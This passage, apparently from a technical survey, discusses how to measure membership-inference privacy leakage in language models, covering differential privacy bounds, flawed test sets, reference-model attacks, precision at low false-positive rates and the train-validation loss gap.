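Differential privacy limits how much any one text can affect the trained model, instead of reducing overfitting in general. In the definition that Yeom and colleagues use, a training algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $Y$ of possible models,

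$$\Pr[A(S) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S') \in Y].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. To give language models this guarantee, developers usually use DP-SGD, which limits how much each text can change the parameters at each step and then adds random noise. DP-SGD satisfies a slightly weaker version of differential privacy that allows a small extra probability $\delta$.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the probability that an attacker flags a text when the model trained on it, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the probability when another text took its place. Then $p_{\text{in}} \le e^{\varepsilon}p_{\text{out}}$, so

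$$\text{advantage} = p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}} \le (e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,p_{\text{out}} \le e^{\varepsilon}-1.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.105. The bound reaches 1 at $\varepsilon = \ln 2$, or about 0.69, and is uninformative above that because no attacker's advantage can exceed 1.

Applying the definition to texts the attacker does *not* flag gives a tighter limit, $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which is 0.34 at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ but 0.9999 at $\varepsilon = 10$. The TPR at 1% FPR can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times 1%, or 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$. When $\varepsilon$ is above about 4.6, this bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the TPR.

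Differential privacy can work far better in practice than these bounds guarantee. Mattern and colleagues trained GPT-2 on AG News with DP-SGD and ran their neighbour attack. The TPR at 1% FPR fell from 8.29% without differential privacy to 1.52% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 1.29% at $\varepsilon = 5$. The bounds hold even against an attacker who knows every other training text. This attacker knew none of them, so a stronger attack might have identified more members.

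Mattern and colleagues give no perplexities for the private models, which leaves open how much prediction suffered. *LoRA-Leak* reports both sides of the trade-off for Llama-2:

| | Validation loss: ordinary | $\varepsilon = 10$ | Gap: ordinary | $\varepsilon = 10$ | Best AUC: ordinary | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1.098 | 1.223 | 0.059 | −0.011 | 0.765 | 0.539 |
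| OAsst | 1.041 | 1.080 | 0.007 | −0.034 | 0.721 | 0.525 |
| MedQA | 0.950 | 1.090 | 0.021 | −0.009 | 0.775 | 0.527 |

The attacks did little better than guessing, but perplexity rose by 4% to 15%, and training took 7 to 31 times as long. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 barely reduced the AUCs further and made the models much worse at predicting new text.

The private models also help to interpret the dropout results. They leaked almost nothing, so their negative gaps probably reflect validation texts that were slightly easier than the training texts. Subtracting these offsets from the gaps of the dropout models leaves an estimate of the part due to memorization. In the normal model of losses, the AUC also implies a signal strength, $d/s$. The two estimates can be compared as dropout rises from none to 95%:

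| | Corrected gap, no dropout | Corrected gap, 95% dropout | Fall in gap | Fall in signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.070 | 0.025 | 64% | 61% |
| OAsst | 0.043 | 0.016 | 63% | 53% |
| MedQA | 0.033 | 0.018 | 45% | 35% |

The signal fell roughly in proportion to the corrected gap, as expected if the gap causes the leakage. The match is only approximate because the offsets vary with $\varepsilon$. With the offsets from the models with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the falls in the gap would be between 43% and 54%.

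## How should privacy risk be measured?

The dropout experiments were easy to interpret because *LoRA-Leak* kept the model, data and epochs fixed and reported both losses alongside each AUC. Many attack scores come without those details, and some come from test sets on which an attack could score well without using the model at all. A developer who plans ahead can avoid both problems. For a fine-tuned model, the procedure could look like this:

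1. Before training, draw a few thousand texts at random from the collection and flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set.
2. Train the model as planned, then train a reference model in the same way on none of the chosen texts.
3. Run several attacks on the exact version that will be released.
4. Report the TPR at a low FPR and the precision it implies, along with the number of epochs, the training loss and the validation loss.
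5. Repeat the analysis for each kind of text, and repeat the training if the budget allows.

### Testing the version that will be released

Almost any attack looks strong on a model fine-tuned for ten epochs, so an AUC of 0.95 could come from an excellent attack on a lightly trained model or a mediocre attack on an overfitted one. The number of epochs isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because the learning rate, tuning method and dataset size also affect how much each epoch leaks. The training and validation losses provide much of the missing information. The difference between them is the generalization gap, and comparing them across checkpoints shows whether the validation loss has passed its minimum.

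Later stages of training also change the result. When Banaei and colleagues trained their OLMo models to be chat assistants, the average effect of one exposure fell to 70% of its original size after training on example conversations. It then rose to 90% after training on human preferences and stayed near that level during reinforcement learning.

Which documents were exposed also changed after the chat recipe. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while for arXiv papers it rose from 0.718 to 0.737. Across document pairs, the effect before the chat recipe correlated at only 0.32 with the effect after it. Measurement noise would lower this correlation even if the same documents had stayed exposed, so the actual change may be smaller. Still, a developer who tested only the earlier version would learn more about the released model's average leakage than about which documents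 it exposes.

### Test sets that give the answer away

Researchers who attack someone else's model usually cannot randomly choose which texts it trains on. Many build a test set afterwards, taking members from sources the developer probably used and non-members from text published after training ended. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with "blind" attacks, which use only the text and not the model.

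One of the datasets, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later. The simplest blind attack labeled a passage a member if the latest date in it was before 2023. It identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published attack, which had access to a model, identified 43.2%. A classifier based only on which words appeared in the passage identified 94.7%.

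| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Best blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book passages) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Das and colleagues trained the word-based classifiers on labeled members and non-members before testing them on the rest, an advantage that many membership attacks lack. The test sets are still flawed, because a high score is not evidence of leakage if the words alone separate the two groups. The published attacks may have detected some real memorization, but nobody can tell how much from these scores.

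Moving the dates closer together helps only partly. Papers posted to arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template, because GPT-4's release and the conference deadline both fell in March. In the comparison with all earlier papers, every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later was a member. That rule alone produced the 10.6% in the table, with no false positives.

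Filtering the two groups until they look alike on average still leaves outliers, and results at a low FPR depend on those texts. LAION-MI, a test set of images and captions, uses foreign-language captions translated into English as non-members, and keeps only a subset that is hard to distinguish from the members on average. A blind attack still caught 8.9% of members at a 1% FPR, compared with 2.5% for the best published attack.

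Even in a controlled experiment, a difference in text format can look like leakage. In one part of their study, Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers into the training data as LaTeX source, while the papers they left out were text extracted from PDFs. The resulting AUC of 0.627 suggested leakage. But the twin model, which had trained on neither group, separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers rescored both groups in the same format, the twin's AUC fell to 0.47 or 0.48, about what guessing would give.

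This suggests two checks for any test set: training a blind classifier on the texts, and running the attack on a model that trained on neither group. Both should give an AUC near 0.5. The first can detect words and dates that distinguish the groups, and the second can reveal that one group is easier to predict.

Das and colleagues recommend attacking models that have a genuine split between training and test data, such as those trained on the Pile. Newer benchmarks, including OLMoMIA and OLMo-Detect, use the OLMo models, whose training data is public. OLMo-Detect matches members and non-members on quality, date and vocabulary, but not on difficulty. Banaei and colleagues also matched documents on difficulty and assigned them to be members or non-members by coin flip. Their best attack without a reference model had an AUC of only 0.566, which they take as evidence that such attacks mostly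 measure how surprising a text is.

If the question is whether a patient's records were in the training data, evaluators should randomly assign whole patients, rather than individual notes, to the training or held-out set. Assigning each note separately would split some patients' notes between the two sets. The model would then have learned something about many non-members, and the test would understate the leakage.

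Duan and colleagues found that small changes to a training text can make existing attacks classify it as a non-member. But an auditor may care more about the information than the exact wording. In the LaTeX experiment, training on a paper's LaTeX text also affected the loss on its PDF version, about 35% as much as it affected the loss on the LaTeX itself, though the margin of error was wide (10% to 53%).

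### Why a weak attack proves little

A successful attack shows the minimum that a model leaks, so an audit that finds little leakage may simply have used a weak attack. On the models that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned, the loss attack barely beat guessing, while a stronger attack had average AUCs above 0.9.

Developers are well placed to run a strong membership inference attack because they have the data and code needed to train a closely matched reference model. In the OLMo experiment, AI2's rerun with the data in a different order recovered 92% of the exact counterfactual's AUC advantage over guessing, so one extra training run may provide most of the benefit. For a fine-tuned model, that roughly doubles the training compute, which is often practical. For a large pretrained model, a developer could repeat only the last stage, as Banaei and colleagues did, though this measures leakage only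 from that stage.

The score that works best without a reference may not work best with one. In that experiment, Min-K%++ alone had an AUC of 0.559, compared with 0.527 for Min-K%. The reference ratio alone had an AUC of 0.767. Combining it with Min-K% raised the AUC to 0.816, but combining it with Min-K%++ lowered it to 0.665. A developer should therefore try several attacks, pick the best one using half of the test texts, and report its result on the other half. Using the same texts for both would overstate the result, because the best attack's lead would be partly luck.

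When a developer uses differential privacy, it sets an upper bound on leakage. The best attack's result gives a lower bound. The true risk lies somewhere between the two, and the gap can be large.

### What a flagged text means

AUC and TPR describe how an attack treats members and non-members separately. Someone who sees a flagged text wants to know how likely it is to be a member. This is the attack's precision, and it also depends on the share $\pi$ of candidate texts that are members:

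$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The reference ratio with the exact counterfactual had a TPR of 3.8% at 1% FPR for documents seen once. Applied to 100,000 candidate texts, it would give:

| Share of members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

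The top row has only 200 members, and the attack finds about eight of them along with nearly a thousand false alarms. Most published tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the bottom row. The row that applies depends on the attacker. Someone screening random web pages may have very few members among the candidates, while a hospital employee checking the names of patients from one clinic may have a high share. The developer usually can't know this share, so it makes sense to report precision for several values of it.

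Equivalently, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is a member by TPR/FPR, which is 3.8 here. Even an attack that caught every member at 1% FPR would multiply the odds by only 100, giving a precision of 17% when 0.2% of candidates are members. Reliable accusations in that setting require a much lower FPR.

A stricter threshold helps only if the TPR falls by a smaller factor than the FPR. For the plain reference ratio, it falls by a larger one. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 0.19%, so a flag multiplied the odds of membership by only 1.9 and was weaker evidence than at the looser threshold. When Banaei and colleagues divided each document's ratio by its standard error, the TPR at the same FPR was 2.94%, which multiplies the odds by 29. If 0.2% of the documents are members, the precision is still only about 6%, but if half are, it is 97%. The two scores had nearly the same AUC, so comparing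 AUCs would have hidden this difference.

They also tested whether an attacker could produce a list of members that is about 95% correct, using a standard statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries. With the plain ratio and one threshold for all documents, the list was empty even when half of the candidates were members. With the standardized ratio, it contained on average 54 of the 4,832 members when half of the candidates were members, and about two when a fifth were. Separate lists for each type of document, with their own comparison texts, contained 1,265 members when half of the candidates were members, but only five when 5% were.

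Measuring a low FPR takes many non-members. With 1,000 of them, the threshold for 1% FPR depends on about ten texts, and chance can change that number by about three in either direction, so the real FPR could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% with the same relative precision would take 10,000 non-members. The few thousand texts in the first step of the procedure are therefore enough for a 1% threshold but not for a much stricter one.

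Outside attackers have a harder time because they may have no comparable non-members. Hayes and colleagues describe setting the FPR in practice as an unresolved problem, since it would take cooperation from model developers or data owners. This difficulty gives people some protection, but a developer should not rely on it, because an attacker with access to similar records, such as a former employee, might have suitable non-members.

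### Decisions about single texts

An attack's overall score can stay stable while its decisions about particular texts change from one training run to the next. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so texts, varying only the random order of the data. They attacked every copy with LiRA, using the same reference models each time, and calculated each text's flip rate, the chance that the attack makes different decisions about the text on two randomly chosen copies. If the attack flags a text as training data on a share $p$ of the copies, the flip rate is approximately $2p(1-p)$, which is zero when all the copies agree and one half when they split evenly.

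The AUC barely varied across the copies, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. But at an FPR of 2%, the decisions on about 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that between roughly 41% and 59% of the copies led to a flag. A looser category, highly unstable decisions, covered 39.8% of members. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of correct detections were of texts with coin-flip decisions.

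Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct guess about such a text is not reliable knowledge of its membership. This is a fair warning about individual verdicts, but "coin flip" can be misleading. At an FPR of 2%, a member that the attack flags in half of the copies is flagged 25 times as often as a typical non-member, and only about 0.03% of non-members were this unstable. A flag on one copy can therefore still be evidence of membership, and the precision formula shows how strong that evidence is on average. The instability does undermine a negative result for a single person. An attack that misses a patient's note in one training run may well find it in the next, so a developer who retrains a model regularly should repeat the audit each time.

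Averages also hide differences between kinds of text. The members that Hayes and colleagues could detect most confidently tended to be longer and to contain rarer words, but in the OLMo experiment, short StackExchange posts were the easiest to detect. Length seems to help within one kind of text, up to a point. For arXiv papers with at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 using the first 16 tokens and 0.726 using the first 4,096. Using the remaining tokens added only 0.003. More tokens average out the noise within a document, but not the differences between documents, which are much larger for arXiv papers. A developer should report results separately by source and length, and look closely at the highest-scoring members.

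### Membership and extraction are different risks

A membership score does not show whether the model would reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass. Of these, 713 were in the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was about one in 150, and for most texts it was below one in $10^{43}$. They found no correlation between the risk of membership inference and the risk of extraction.

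The experiment shows that a text can be detectable without being extractable, but it is a weak test of whether the two risks are related. The model could reproduce almost nothing, so there was hardly any extraction for a membership score to predict. Both risks might rise together in a larger model or one trained for many epochs. A developer still needs to test them separately, because membership matters when a hospital wants to hide who its patients are, while extraction matters when the training data contains passwords or card numbers.

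### One text or a whole collection

Evidence too weak to identify one document can be strong for a group. The 13 matched pairs that are enough to detect training on a collection follow from a short calculation. Let $d$ be the average difference between the inserted documents and their partners, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across pairs. Averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a one-sided test at the 5% level succeeds 80% of the time when

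$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2.$$

The two numbers in the numerator come from the normal curve, one for the 5% level and one for the 80% success rate. With the exact counterfactual as reference, $d$ is 0.71 and $n$ is just over 12, which rounds up to 13. Without pairing, Banaei and colleagues distinguished groups of members from groups of non-members with an AUC of 0.949 for groups of ten and 0.990 for groups of twenty, up from 0.767 for single documents.

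These numbers assume that every document in the collection was in the training data. If only half were, the average effect would be half as large, and the test would need about four times as many pairs. A positive result would not show which half the developer had used. The test also needs non-members from the same source, because otherwise general learning could produce a false positive, as it did with the unseen arXiv papers.

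Banaei and colleagues propose that claims about single documents should come with the TPR at a low FPR and the precision at a stated share of members, and that results with only an AUC should count as evidence about collections. The first recommendation is sound, but the second is a little generous, because an AUC from mismatched groups is not good evidence about a collection either. For personal data, results on single documents matter most because the harm falls on one person at a time. A publisher asking whether a developer used its archive may need only evidence about the collection.

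### The loss gap as a warning sign

Running all these tests at every checkpoint would take a lot of compute. The generalization gap takes very little, because it needs only two easily computed losses and no reference model. It correlated strongly with attack success in the 375 fine-tuning evaluations, and the dropout experiments suggest that the memorization behind the gap causes much of the leakage. A widening gap is therefore a good reason to run a proper attack, and may lead a developer to stop training sooner.

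A small gap is much less informative. In *JUMP*, a gap of 0.085 nats accompanied an AUC of 0.90. The OLMo experiment shows why no single cutoff would work. Across different types of real documents seen once, the average effect of training ranged only from 0.018 to 0.026 nats, but the AUC ranged from 0.713 to 0.962. StackExchange posts and arXiv papers had similar average effects, but the papers' scores varied far more. Under the normal model of losses, the two AUCs imply about three times as much noise for the papers as for the posts.

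Validation texts that are easier or harder than the training texts also distort the gap, but assigning texts by coin flip largely prevents this.

A reasonable compromise is to calibrate the train-validation gap against measured leakage for one setup. The developer runs the full attack at a few checkpoints and uses the gap to estimate leakage at those in between. Changing the dataset, tuning method or model size would require a new calibration. If a reference model is available, the developer can get a better indicator by taking the difference between members' and non-members' average calibrated scores and dividing it by the spread of the non-members' scores, which accounts for noise. However, computing this indicator takes nearly all the work of an attack.

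The average gap can also be near zero when a few texts are badly exposed, which is one reason Baidoo and Diboo called for broader benchmarks. They suggest comparing member and non-member losses at the same percentile as well as on average. Suppose non-member losses average 3.4 nats with a standard deviation of 0.5, and training lowers the loss by 2 nats on a random 1% of members and leaves the rest alone. The average gap is only 0.02 nats, but the gap at the 0.5th percentile is 0.7 nats, with a loss of 2.1 for non-members and 1.4 for members. This comparison would still miss difficult texts whose loss fell only to an ordinary level, so it works better if the developer first subtracts a reference model's loss on each text.

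Baidoo and Diboo also want researchers to report several metrics, including the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less, and to compare each attack with random guessing or a simple perplexity rule. They recommend separate results for different model architectures and for pretraining, fine-tuning and instruction tuning. The evidence supports most of this. Masked and left-to-right models produce different kinds of loss, and one pass of pretraining leaks far less than several epochs of fine-tuning. Their criticism of existing work is less reliable, since they wrongly list the random splits of Hayes and colleagues among test sets assembled after training.

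Their own benchmark has a more serious flaw. It combines five signals of leakage into a score for each text, then averages that score over all members and non-members together. With equal numbers of each, a model whose members all score 0.9 and whose non-members all score 0.1 would average 0.5, the same as a model that leaks nothing and gives every text a score of 0.5.
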